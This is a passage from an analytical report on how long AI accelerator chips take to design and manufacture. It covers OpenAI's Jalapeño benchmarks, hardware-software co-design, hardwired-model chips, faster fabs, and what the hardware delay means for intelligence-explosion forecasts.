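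In one test, a kernel for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, went from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours, according to Infobae. The final percentage is more informative than the 287-fold improvement because the starting point was so slow. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts on selected parts of GPT-OSS, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The whole model did not speed up by that much.

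AI also helped OpenAI get three open-weight models running fast within two months, although none was in the original production plan. For DeepSeek R1, Codex had to write kernels for a kind of attention that OpenAI had never implemented on the chip. This is some of the strongest evidence for AI's contribution, because software could otherwise have become the new bottleneck once design got faster. TechInsights still considers the software's immaturity a weakness.

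### Jalapeño compared with Blackwell and Rubin

OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, to compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell systems. The figures below are for prompt and answer tokens combined, divided by the rated power of each chip package.

| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's peak throughput per watt | Jalapeño's reduction in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9× | 1.7× |
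| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7× | 3.6× |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5× | 3.4× |

If chips are scarcer than electricity, throughput per chip matters more than throughput per watt, and the GB300 ranks ahead of Jalapeño. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and a GB300 package at 1,400. Multiplying OpenAI's per-watt figures by these ratings shows that one Jalapeño processes about 17% fewer tokens per second than one GB300 on DeepSeek R1, and about 23% fewer on Kimi K2.5. The GB300 has two compute dies, while Jalapeño has one.

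OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño has 104 times the GB300's throughput per watt on DeepSeek R1 when each user receives 169 tokens per second. That was the fastest speed the GB300 reached in the test, and the GB300 could serve very few users at that speed. Jalapeño's 1.7-fold advantage at peak throughput is a better guide to the cost of ordinary use.

Part of Jalapeño's advantage comes from its balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. B0 is designed for 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and has 15.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or about 870 operations per byte. By the earlier formula for dense models, it needs about 218 simultaneous users to keep its multipliers busy during decode. Rubin needs 456 to 651, depending on which of Nvidia's peak figures is used. OpenAI settled the chip's architecture after its first reasoning model appeared, when long answers were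 already making decode more important.

Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but they did not run the full set of tests themselves, and OpenAI supplied the numbers. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. They did not include AgentX, a harder SemiAnalysis benchmark whose long, multi-turn conversations would be closer to the work of agents. The models tested were also older and smaller than the newest open-weight models.

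Shan and colleagues think Rubin is a fairer comparison for Jalapeño than Blackwell, because Rubin also uses HBM4 and was already shipping. They compared Jalapeño with Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar, even though only the Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Jalapeño could improve once OpenAI adds this method.

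Both chips were at an early stage, and neither set of results came from an independent laboratory. Some of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from Broadcom's lower profit margin. By the time most Jalapeños arrive in late 2027, Nvidia will probably be selling a successor to Rubin, so a lead over Rubin in 2026 may not last.

### Why Ho doubts that OpenAI will repeat it

OpenAI's second chip was approaching tape-out at the end of September 2026, and the third was already in development. The first two tape-outs will therefore be at least ten months apart, even though the projects overlap.

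Ho told Tom's Hardware that he doubted OpenAI would run nine-month projects back to back. New memory, packaging and manufacturing processes would not be ready that often, and a chip only 2% better than the last would not justify changing a whole fleet. He also expected some designs to take longer than Jalapeño, particularly if they use the difficult features that OpenAI left out of it. He would not promise to finish the next chip in nine months, but he said AI would speed up the work.

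## Designing chips, software and models together

For Jalapeño, OpenAI planned the models, wrote the kernels and specified the chip, so it could change each to suit the others. Engineers call this co-design. It helps architects predict future workloads, because they know which models their company is planning, and lets programmers who know the chip in advance have its software ready when it arrives.

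Only the second benefit shortens the schedule. In the earlier hypothetical project, the first chips arrive in month 22 and the first racks enter production in month 26. Suppose the programmers need eight months to write the kernels. If they wait for real chips, they finish in month 30, and the racks have little useful work for four months. If they start on a simulator in month 18, they finish in month 26, when the racks are ready. A better forecast would make the racks more useful, but they would still enter production in month 26 unless the forecast also prevented a late change to the specification.

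The simulator's accuracy limits how well early kernels can be tuned. OpenAI's simulator was within 5% of real hardware, which is accurate enough to choose between two kernels whose speeds differ by 20%, but it could easily misjudge two that differ by 4%. Simpler models can be much further off. In *Learning to Formulate*, Ding and Shang (2026) used a formula to predict how long an AI-written attention kernel would take on an Nvidia chip. With the longest context they tested, the kernel took almost three times as long as predicted.

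### Why separate optimisation can fail

Ding and Shang write the joint design of chip and software as a single problem:

minimise *L*(*s*, *h*), subject to *A*(*h*) ≤ *A*max and *s* ∈ *S*(*h*)

Here *h* is the chip, *s* is the software and *L* is the latency, the time the software takes to run on the chip. *A*(*h*) is the chip's area, which must stay within the budget *A*max. *S*(*h*) is the set of legal programs, those that fit the chip's memory, registers and other limits.

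Companies usually split this problem between two teams, and a small example adapted from the paper shows what they can miss. Designers can give a chip one or two units of registers and one or two units of on-chip memory. Each unit takes up 1 square millimetre, and the total area can't exceed 4 square millimetres. Program A needs one unit of each and takes 10 milliseconds on any chip. Program B needs two units of each and takes 1 millisecond.

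| Registers | Memory | Area (mm²) | Legal programs | Best latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | A | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | A | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | A | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | A and B | 1 |

Suppose the company starts with the smallest chip. The software team can't use program B because it doesn't fit. The chip team measures program A and finds that neither more registers nor more memory makes it faster, so it keeps the chip small. The teams can keep taking turns without ever finding the design that is ten times as fast. Even a team that changes the software and one hardware limit together won't find it, because B needs both more registers and more memory.

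Something similar happened in one of Ding and Shang's simulations. A program that worked on matrices in blocks of 64 by 64 numbers needed 173 registers and ran slower on the original chip than programs with smaller blocks. The smaller-block programs didn't need extra registers, so enlarging the register file looked wasteful too. When registers, cache and the shape of the matrix operations could all change together, the best design used the large block. That design ran at least 2.93 times as fast as the original on every task in the study.

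### Wall relaxation

Listing every combination of chip and program soon becomes impossible as the number of choices grows. Ding and Shang propose a search method called wall relaxation, in which a "wall" is a hardware limit that makes some programs illegal. The method starts from a chip within the budget and repeats these steps:

1. Find the fastest legal program for the current chip.
2. Remove each wall in turn and solve again. If no faster program becomes legal, ignore that wall for now.
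3. Raise each remaining wall by one or two steps, and raise pairs of them together. Each time, find the best program again and calculate the time saved per unit of extra area.
4. Buy the upgrade with the best ratio that fits the budget, then measure the new design to check the prediction.
5. Give back any capacity that the new program doesn't need.

If *T*(*h*) is the latency of the best program on chip *h*, the value of moving to a larger chip *h′* is:

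time saved per unit of area = (*T*(*h*) − *T*(*h′*)) / (*A*(*h′*) − *A*(*h*))

The basic method fails on the example above. Removing only the register wall or only the memory wall leaves program B blocked by the other, so step 2 discards both options. A variant that also removes walls in pairs does find program B, and gives the double upgrade a value of (10 − 1) / (4 − 2), or 4.5 milliseconds per square millimetre. The variant needs more computation, and it could still miss a program that needs three upgrades at once.

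Ding and Shang tested wall relaxation on a simulated GPU called Ventus, running a language model with only half a billion weights. The search covered 12 register-capacity combinations, nine prefill programs and seven decode programs. Starting from small chips, it made prefill 2.77 times as fast, decode 1.60 times as fast and a mixture of the two 2.38 times as fast. Each time, it reached the best design available. Detailed simulation confirmed the predicted gains for all ten upgrades it chose.

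With so few options, though, the test is weak evidence that the method searches efficiently. Random search found the same best designs after trying 12 chips. The size of the gains also depends on how poor the starting chip was. The larger starting chips were already the best available, so the method could not improve on them.

A broader study of the same GPU used an ordinary solver instead of wall relaxation and allowed changes to 27 hardware settings. The table gives clock cycles relative to the original chip and software, for the slowest case of each task.

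| What could change | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 0.758 | 0.934 |
| Chip only | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Both | 0.377 | 0.428 |

Ding and Shang emphasise that a jointly designed system is 2.2 times as fast as one in which only the software changes. Compared with changing only the chip, however, joint design saves 14% of the cycles in prefill and 6% in decode. Most of the improvement in this study came from having a better chip, so a company that designs one anyway would gain much less from optimising the software at the same time. The simulated GPU is also tiny, at 1.11 square millimetres. More than 700 would fit on the largest die a lithography machine can expose.

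The method also takes the workload as given. If the architects optimise for the wrong AI models, even a perfect solver will find the best chip for those models rather than the ones the chip will run.

### Planning a chip with simulators and agents

Google's TPU architects use an AI assistant, described in *Coco*, to study that choice. When they update their specifications and their assumptions about models each quarter, a new system's projected advantage over the old one can shift by tens of percent. Someone then has to work out how much of the shift comes from the chip, the models, and the way the work is divided among chips. Without the assistant, a senior architect may spend hours or days searching old simulation runs.

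Coco stores every simulation run in a database. AI agents retrieve and compare the results with a library of tools, and architects explore them on interactive charts with a chat panel beside them. Language models have no training data on a chip that doesn't exist yet, so the agents have to fetch each number with a database query, which the architect can inspect. The agents can also find configurations that performed worse in the simulations and explain why, for example why a model's experts were spread over 16 chips in one network design and 64 in another.

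One analysis compared Google's Ironwood chip with its next inference chip, the TPU 8i, which has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory instead of 128. The larger memory helped mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 64 experts when the response had to arrive in under two seconds. With more experts or a looser time limit, the advantage faded. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer, well above that range, so the value of the larger memory depends on which kind of model becomes popular.

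Google aims to halve the time needed to set up simulations and draw conclusions from them, but it has not published a measured saving. If simulation and analysis take three months of a six-month architecture stage, meeting the target would save about six weeks. The architects might instead spend those weeks studying more designs, which would improve the chip but not finish it sooner.

Coco works on Google's private data. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework from the University of California, Berkeley, that researchers elsewhere can use to build their own design loops. In a typical loop, an agent writes a circuit, several machines simulate it, and a program compares its speed with a target and sends the results back to the agent. The user decides which steps the agent controls and which always run, so the agent cannot skip a test. The agent also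 works in an isolated software environment, where it cannot copy the reference design it is supposed to beat.

In one case study, agents added features to BOOM, an open-source RISC-V processor, and the modified design completed all 25 trillion instructions of a standard benchmark suite. In another, the agents built a model of BOOM for gem5, a widely used simulator, and adjusted it to match the RTL. The second result could matter more for the schedule, because programmers can rely on an early simulator only if it behaves like the chip. However, BOOM is a general-purpose processor, and Cui and colleagues did not repeat this work on an AI accelerator.

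### What DeepSeek changed and what it asked for

DeepSeek could not change its chips, so it designed its model to suit them. Besides using 8-bit arithmetic and a small KV cache, it limited how many servers each token can be sent to. Without that limit, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek split the 256 experts in each layer into eight groups of 32, put one group on each server, and allowed a token to use experts on at most four servers. At most four copies of the token then cross the slow network between servers, and the faster links inside each server pass them on to the right GPUs.

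Zhao and colleagues also published a list of requests to hardware makers. They wanted 8-bit matrix units that add up products more precisely, because Nvidia's H800 dropped too many digits during the addition. They wanted those units to apply the scaling factors that keep small groups of 8-bit numbers in range, which DeepSeek had to do on slower circuits. They also asked for separate hardware to handle communication, since moving data took up to 20 of the 132 processor cores on each GPU during training.

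Nvidia's Blackwell already had built-in support for such scaling factors, so Nvidia had foreseen one of these needs. The list appeared in May 2025, about three months before Nvidia said that Rubin had taped out, which was too late for a major change to Rubin. Nvidia could meet a request it hadn't foreseen only in a later generation, released well over two years after DeepSeek trained the model that prompted the request.

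### Ricursive Intelligence's case for faster design

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025 to close this gap. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Mirhoseini argues that companies can do little co-design of chips and models today because developers create new AI methods much faster than anyone can build chips for them. If chip design were much faster, models and chips could evolve together. Goldie adds that slow design forces companies to be very selective. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports her view that companies could have custom chips for all kinds of uses if a chip took a week to design.

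Many specialists start from the same mismatch. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Mirhoseini and OpenAI's Richard Ho, describes it and says that co-design is still far from mainstream. *Beyond Moore's Law* calls for rapid prototyping that would cut the hardware cycle to months, or possibly weeks.

Some kinds of co-design are still possible when chip design is slow. Google and OpenAI can adjust a planned model and a planned chip to each other in simulation many times before tape-out. But they can't build a chip in response to a model that already works and have it running while that model is still new. Faster design would only partly solve this, because the work after tape-out took about 14 months for Rubin. If a chip could be designed in a week, its architects would have to forecast a little over a year ahead instead of two or three, which is much easier,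 but several new models could still appear before the chip did.

Ricursive has raised $335 million and been valued at $4 billion, but it has published little evidence about chips. In January 2026, CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* said the company's case rested mainly on its founders' reputation and earlier work. That month, the founders told Sequoia Capital, one of their investors, that they would release their first product within a year. In October they said their system optimises a whole chip at once, instead of optimising dozens of blocks separately, and produces wavy layouts. Infobae reports that they promised to share more details later.

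Ricursive Intelligence's main public result is a language model. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a model with 65 billion weights that cost $32 million to develop and scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of agentic coding. A private version runs the company's chip design platform. Ricursive designed the model for Nvidia's hardware and made it dense to keep the training software simple. Training reached 40% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed without custom kernels.

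DeepSeek also designed its model for Nvidia chips but chose a mixture of experts, so knowing the hardware does not determine the model's design. Ricursive's Ripple uses all its weights for every token, so it needs about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3 but avoids the work of routing tokens between experts. Ripple is good evidence that Ricursive can fit a model to existing chips. The claim that it can adapt chips to models just as quickly is untested, because Ricursive has not yet published a finished chip or a measured cut in design time.

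### Secrecy, cost and lock-in

Chip architects designing for a future model need to know what its developers are planning, and those plans are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Nvidia sells to companies that compete with one another, and Broadcom works on chips for Google, Meta and OpenAI. A developer that tells such a supplier about its next model has to trust that the information won't influence a rival's chip. Goldie says that Ricursive will keep its customers' data separate and train its systems on artificial examples rather than on that data. This protects the customers' circuit designs but doesn't tell an architect which models to expect. DeepSeek avoided the problem by publishing its requests, but they were based on a model it had already finished.

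Companies that develop both chips and AI models don't have to share their plans with an outside chip designer, so co-design favours Google over a small AI developer that buys chips. Ricursive wants to make the industry "designless", so that companies could order custom chips without employing hundreds of designers, much as foundries let chip companies operate without their own factories.

Cheaper design would let more companies develop custom chips, but each chip would still need a large workload to pay for itself. Suppose a chip costs $250 million to develop and cuts a company's computing costs by 30%. It breaks even only if the company would otherwise have spent about $830 million on that computing over the chip's life. If automation cut the development cost to $50 million, the threshold would fall to about $170 million. The threshold could not fall much further for a chip made on an advanced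 process, because the masks alone cost tens of millions of dollars.

The more closely a chip fits one kind of model, the less useful it becomes if developers switch to another kind. *Beyond Moore's Law* describes several older machines that suffered from an unbalanced design. The STAR supercomputer relied so heavily on vector units that preparing them for work took up most of the running time. EPIC, a processor architecture from the 1990s, depended on compilers that were not yet good enough and on a new instruction set that disrupted existing software. Co-design worked much better for Anton, a 2008 machine that simulated molecules about 500 times as fast as ordinary hardware of the time. But the laws that govern molecules don't change every few months, so Anton's designers had a far more stable target than AI chip designers have.

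*Beyond Moore's Law* recommends combining fixed circuits for the most important operations with a more flexible unit for new ones, even if this loses some efficiency. The loss may be small. In Ding and Shang's simulations, a chip specialised for decode ran it 3.58 times as fast as the original chip but lost prefill performance. The balanced chip was 3.4 to 3.7 times as fast as the original on the individual decode tests. OpenAI seems to have made a similar choice with Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis credits the chip's performance to extreme co-design of hardware and software, but describes it as a general inference chip that does well in all scenarios.

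## Reusing parts, changing fewer layers and manufacturing faster

A company can also shorten the cycle by skipping steps instead of automating them. It can reuse most of an old chip's design, change only a few layers of a finished chip, use a chip that it can rewire after manufacture, or find a faster factory.

| Method | What it avoids | Time saved | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused chiplets | Designing the unchanged dies again | Months, if the reused die is the slowest to design | Links between dies, harder packaging | Meta's MTIA |
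| Partial mask changes | Most of the design and manufacturing work | More than a year | Each chip runs one model | Taalas' HC1 |
| Reconfigurable chips | All manufacturing after a change | About a year | Speed, energy and silicon area | FPGAs |
| Priority lots | Queues in the factory | Several weeks | A higher price, delays for other customers | Hot lots |
| Single-wafer processing | Waiting for batches | About ten weeks per production run (target) | More machines per wafer produced | Rapidus |
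| Direct writing | Mask making | A week or two | Hours of writing per wafer and layer | eASIC prototypes |

### Chiplets and Meta's release schedule

A chiplet is a die that does one job, such as arithmetic or networking, and works with other dies in the same package. If the connections between the dies stay the same, a company can redesign one chiplet and keep the others, along with their masks. However, the links between dies use silicon and energy that a single die would not need.

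The time saved depends on which die changes. Suppose a compute die needs 18 months to reach tape-out and a network die needs 12. Reusing the network die saves money but no time, because the package can't be completed without the new compute die. Reusing the compute die and updating only the network die saves six months. In both cases the new die still has to be manufactured.

Meta's MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet and two network chiplets. The MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets, and the MTIA 500 has four smaller ones, plus a separate chiplet that connects to the host processor. Meta says it can upgrade each chiplet separately, in months instead of years. The 400, 450 and 500 also share a chassis, rack and network, which should shorten the time between finished chips and working racks.

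The compute chiplet, however, seems to have changed in every generation. The MTIA 400 is five times as fast as the 300 with 8-bit numbers but has only twice as many compute chiplets, so each must be about 2.5 times as fast. The 450 adds circuits for attention and new number formats, and the 500 uses smaller dies. Meta has apparently redesigned the most difficult part each time and reused simpler ones. This makes it cheaper to run several projects at once, but two years often still pass between Meta's workload forecasts and production.

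Meta's release interval was still mostly a plan when it announced these chips in March 2026. The MTIA 300 had recently entered production, according to XPU.pub. Meta had finished laboratory tests of the 400 but not deployed it, and it scheduled the 450 for early 2027 and the 500 for some time in 2027. Meta (2026) also promised a new chip every "six months or less", which would require the 500 to arrive by about September 2027. If it arrived at the end of that year, the average interval would be seven months. Either interval would be fast by industry standards, but with one chip in production, Meta had not yet shown that it could release chips that often.

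### Writing a model into two layers of metal

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, goes much further and builds a chip for one AI model. Its first chip, HC1, contains the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024.

HC1 stores these weights in mask ROM, memory whose contents depend on the wiring and cannot change after manufacture. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and multiply an input by it. Rewritable memory on the same chip holds the KV cache and small adapters, which are extra weights that let a customer fine-tune the model.

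To build a chip for a different model, Taalas changes only two metal layers, which avoids nearly all of the architecture, RTL and layout work. If the 6-nanometre process used for its HC1 chip needs about 81 masks, as TSMC's 5-nanometre process does, the two new masks are about 2.5% of the set.

In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder and chief executive Bajic claims that the company can turn a model it has never seen before into hardware in two months. The Next Platform describes the same two months as the time from model weights to cards a customer can plug into a server.

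Published factory speeds suggest that this is possible with wafers prepared in advance. Even one of the best factories would need about 65 days to make all the layers, so Taalas must either start from stored wafers or use an unusually fast production line. If the masks take 7 days, the 20 remaining layers take one day each, and packaging and testing take 28 days, the total is 55 days. Four weeks for packaging and testing is more believable because HC1 needs no HBM or advanced packaging, both of which have recently been in short supply.

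HC1 is weak evidence for the claim. Willison (2026) noticed in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the model was about 19 months old when the chip appeared, and presumed that Taalas had a long lead time. But for HC1 the company also had to design the base chip from scratch, so the 19 months are a poor guide to how long the next model will take. A better test would be the time between Taalas receiving a second model's weights and delivering working cards.

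### What the hardwired chip gains and loses

HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Reading 8 billion weights from ordinary memory for each token, at half a byte per weight, would take 68 terabytes per second, about 3.5 times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. HC1 avoids these reads because each weight stays where the chip uses it.

Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* puts this at 48 times the speed of a B200 running the same model. Taalas made both measurements, each for a single user. A B200 can serve many users at once, so the difference in cost per token is smaller than 48-fold. Bajic claims that the system costs a twentieth as much to build as its rivals and uses a tenth of the power. He admits that HC1's mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights makes the model's answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. The second generation, HC2, will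 use a standard 4-bit format.

Model size is a more serious limit. HC1 needs 815 square millimetres, close to the maximum for a single die, to hold a model that was small even in 2024. Taalas expects to fit 20 billion weights on each HC2 chip. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, so it would need 34 chips, each with a different part of the model in its wiring. If every chip needs its own two masks, the model needs 68 masks, and the factory has to produce 34 different chips in equal numbers.

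*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes making those masks cheaper by putting the weights into the wiring of metal layers 8 to 11, where the wires are wide enough for older lithography machines. All the chips for a model share the other masks, including the most expensive ones.

AMD announced on 6 August that it would buy Taalas and develop systems that combine the technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions (박, 2026). Taalas had spent only $30 million on development by the time it launched HC1. The price suggests that AMD expects the technology to work in products, though AMD may value the fast circuits more than the two-month turnaround.

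### When a chip for one model pays

A hardwired chip is worth making if it can repay its cost before the owner stops using the model:

turnaround time + payback time < the model's useful life

The payback time for hardwired chips is their cost divided by the monthly saving. Suppose a company spends $5 million a month running a model on general-purpose chips, and hardwired chips would cost $20 million and cut that bill by 80%. They would save $4 million a month and pay for themselves in five months. If the chips arrive two months after the model's weights are final, the model has to stay in use for more than seven months after that date for the company to save money.

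The table compares this with a turnaround of 14 months, as long as Rubin took after tape-out.

| Model's useful life | Profit or loss, 2-month turnaround | Profit or loss, 14-month turnaround |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −$4 million | −$20 million |
| 12 months | +$20 million | −$20 million |
| 24 months | +$68 million | +$20 million |

In the cases that lose the full $20 million, the chips arrive after the company has replaced the model. The example also assumes that the company can rent out its general-purpose chips or use them for other work. If they would sit idle instead, the company saves little more than the cost of their electricity.

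The two sides disagree mainly about how long models stay useful. The Next Platform argued in February 2026 that major releases were becoming less frequent and that users get attached to particular models. Techzine, writing after AMD announced its purchase, objected that model generations are very short, while chips take many months and often years to develop. Techzine's argument is stronger for the best models, because their users usually want the newest version. Small models, which are also the ones that fit on a single chip, may stay useful for longer. One that sorts documents or transcribes speech may do its job well enough for years, and adapters can extend its life.

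Google has apparently reached a similar view of its own large models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip*, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, led a proposal for a chip called Frozen with Gemini's weights built in. Google set it aside because a chip tied to one version of the model would have too short a life. Frozen v2 would instead build in part of Gemini's architecture (the order and shape of its calculations) and leave the weights replaceable.

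The Information's *Google Plans New 'Frozen' Chip to Run Its AI Models* reports that engineers expect the chip to generate 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of energy as Google's newest TPUs. The chip is due in 2028 at the earliest. Google has not confirmed the project, and its engineers are still deciding how much of the model to fix in the hardware.

*Exstill*, a chip design published in November 2026, makes the same compromise. With it, a new model with the same architecture requires only a training run and no new chip. The useful life in the formula then becomes that of the architecture, which can last through several releases, instead of that of one set of weights.

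Frozen v2 would not shorten the chip design cycle, though. Google would have to choose an architecture in 2026 or 2027 that Gemini will still use in 2028 and later. Google controls both the chip and the model, so it can ensure this by keeping the architecture, but its researchers would then have a reason to reject a better one.

### Chips that engineers can rewire

Engineers can change the circuit on an FPGA without manufacturing a new chip. An FPGA contains thousands of small tables connected by programmable switches. A table with four inputs stores 16 bits, one for each combination of inputs, so it can act as any logic gate with four inputs. To change the circuit, engineers load a new file that sets the tables and switches. Loading the file takes seconds, but preparing it can take hours or days.

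With an FPGA, the company still has to design and test the new circuit, but it needs no masks, wafers or packaging. It can also be less cautious, since it can correct a fault by loading another file. Verkor's agent produced an FPGA design for TurboQuant about six weeks after Google announced the method.

FPGAs are slower than custom chips, use more power and take up more area. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) compared the same circuits built on an FPGA and as custom chips, both in 90-nanometre technology. The FPGA versions were three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much power for switching. Circuits made only of lookup tables and simple storage took up 35 times the area. Modern FPGAs also contain ready-made multipliers and memory blocks, which narrow the gap in area and power more than the gap in speed.

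Microsoft has used FPGAs to run neural networks for its Bing search engine, so they can be practical in a data centre. For most language models, however, FPGAs compete mainly with GPUs running new kernels. Engineers can change a kernel as quickly as an FPGA design, and the GPU's multipliers are already custom circuits. FPGAs make most sense for unusual operations that GPUs do badly, or for products that sell too few units to justify a custom chip.

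### Why priority for one customer delays the others

A hot lot goes to the front of the queue at every machine. The factory's capacity stays the same, so most of the waiting the hot lot avoids shifts to other customers.

Giving some lots priority makes the others wait longer, so priority is valuable only while few customers have it. Suppose lots wait 70 days on average and the factory lets 5% of them skip nearly all of the wait. If the machines do as much work as before, the total waiting time does not change, so the other 95% wait about 74 days on average. If the factory gives priority to 20%, the rest wait more than 87 days.

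Hot lots can also reduce a factory's output, because the factory may keep the next machine free until a hot lot arrives so that the lot never waits. If the machine sits idle for as long as it takes to process the lot, each hot lot uses the capacity of two ordinary ones. If 5% of lots are hot, the factory then produces about 5% fewer wafers. A company may gladly pay for this to test its first chips early, but it would be a poor way to make AI chips in large numbers while factories are full.

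### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, wants to make speed its main advantage. Its engineer Kazunari Ishimaru says that an advanced wafer now takes nearly six months to make and that a specialised chip takes about three years from concept to shipment. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company promised at the 2025 Hot Chips conference to cut the production time for 2-nanometre wafers from a typical 120 days to 50, and to 15 for hot lots. The two baselines differ by about two months, so any percentage saving Rapidus claims depends heavily on which one it uses.

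Conventional factories process wafers in batches at some steps, such as heating and cleaning. Suppose a furnace treats 100 wafers at once in five hours, or 20 an hour. Wafers may also have to wait for the batch to fill. A machine that treats one wafer at a time, in five minutes, finishes each wafer 60 times faster but handles only 12 an hour, so the factory would need five such machines to match three furnaces.

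Tom's Hardware therefore expects single-wafer processing to make production more expensive, and warns that it could even lengthen production times if Rapidus bought too few machines and wafers had to queue for them. The 15-day target leaves less than 22 minutes for each of 1,000 steps, including transport. A standard lot can take 45 minutes at a single step, so hot lots would have to be smaller or the machines much faster.

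Rapidus also hopes to reach a commercial yield sooner by processing wafers one at a time, which lets engineers adjust the settings after each wafer instead of waiting for a whole batch. According to Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, older processes took three to six months after tape-out to reach a commercial yield, while advanced ones take about a year. Rapidus wants to return to the shorter time. This could matter as much as producing wafers faster, because fast production is of little use if few of the chips work.

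If Rapidus met its targets for wafer production, masks and first wafers would take about 25 days instead of 8 to 12 weeks, assuming ten days for the masks. Producing the volume wafers would take ten weeks less. Together these would save three to four of the 14 months Rubin needed after tape-out. Rapidus also plans AI design tools, and Ishimaru's goal is to cut design time by more than half. The three years he cites would shrink to 18 months only if bring-up, packaging and software also took half as long.

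None of this has been proven in mass production yet. Rapidus finished building its factory in 2026 and plans mass production for 2027, using a process derived from one that IBM announced in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware. Its speed will matter to a large AI company only after it shows that it can make 2-nanometre chips with a good yield.

### Drawing circuits without masks

The electron beams that draw masks can also draw a circuit directly on the wafer, which avoids both the cost of the masks and the wait for them. The trouble is that a beam has to trace the pattern on every wafer, whereas a scanner projects a whole chip's pattern at once. The writing time follows from the amount of charge the film needs:

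writing time = charge per unit area × area to expose / beam current

A standard wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres. Suppose an electron beam has to expose half of it, the film needs 50 microcoulombs per square centimetre, and the total current is one microampere. Writing one layer then takes 17,500 seconds, or almost five hours, while a scanner may take a minute. A stronger current would be faster, but the electrons would repel one another more, which blurs fine patterns.

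Direct writing is therefore too slow to write every layer of a mass-produced chip, but it could suit a few wafers of a design that changes only one or two layers. The chip company eASIC, which Intel bought in 2018, used it to customise a single layer of connections in prototypes. In the example above, one machine would need about ten hours to write two layers on one wafer, and about ten days for a lot of 25. Making a mask takes about as long, so a company that needs more than one lot would do better to order masks.

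## What the delay means for forecasts of AI designing its own hardware

OpenAI used its models to design Jalapeño, and Jalapeño will run OpenAI's models. If better models design better chips, and better chips allow still more capable models, AI progress could speed itself up. The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion. How fast this could happen through hardware depends on how long each round takes, because a chip cannot help design its successor until it is running in a data centre.

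### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML (which makes lithography machines), which makes each chip better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, which increases the number of chips.

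| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, many months to make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ times |

Effective compute counts more efficient algorithms as extra computing power. Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the percentages do not account for regulation or conflict.

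A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but making as many new chips as already exist takes about a year, according to one estimate based on the growth of Nvidia's revenue. The stock of AI chips has since grown faster, tripling in 2025, which means it doubled in under eight months. But Nvidia's Rubin chip took about 14 months to go from tape-out to large-scale use. Even if AI could design a chip instantly, the chip would take roughly 14 months to reach large-scale use, and then perhaps another eight to supply half of the world's AI compute. A developer could benefit sooner by reserving the first chips for its own research.

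Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because AI companies can observe their own researchers and generate the data to train on. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, the tasks are more varied, and many experiments need physical equipment. The 2026 results at OpenAI and AMD suggest that circuit design is easier to automate than the rest of this work. They provide little evidence about research on manufacturing processes or lithography machines, which is part of the same feedback loop and takes longer to reach the factory.

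Davidson and colleagues describe three ways the loops could combine. In a gradual scenario, progress accelerates only when all three loops work together. In a rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months and then shortens the hardware delays. In a "bumpy" one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until better or more numerous chips arrive. The chip cycle matters most in the bumpy scenario, because it largely determines how long the stall lasts.

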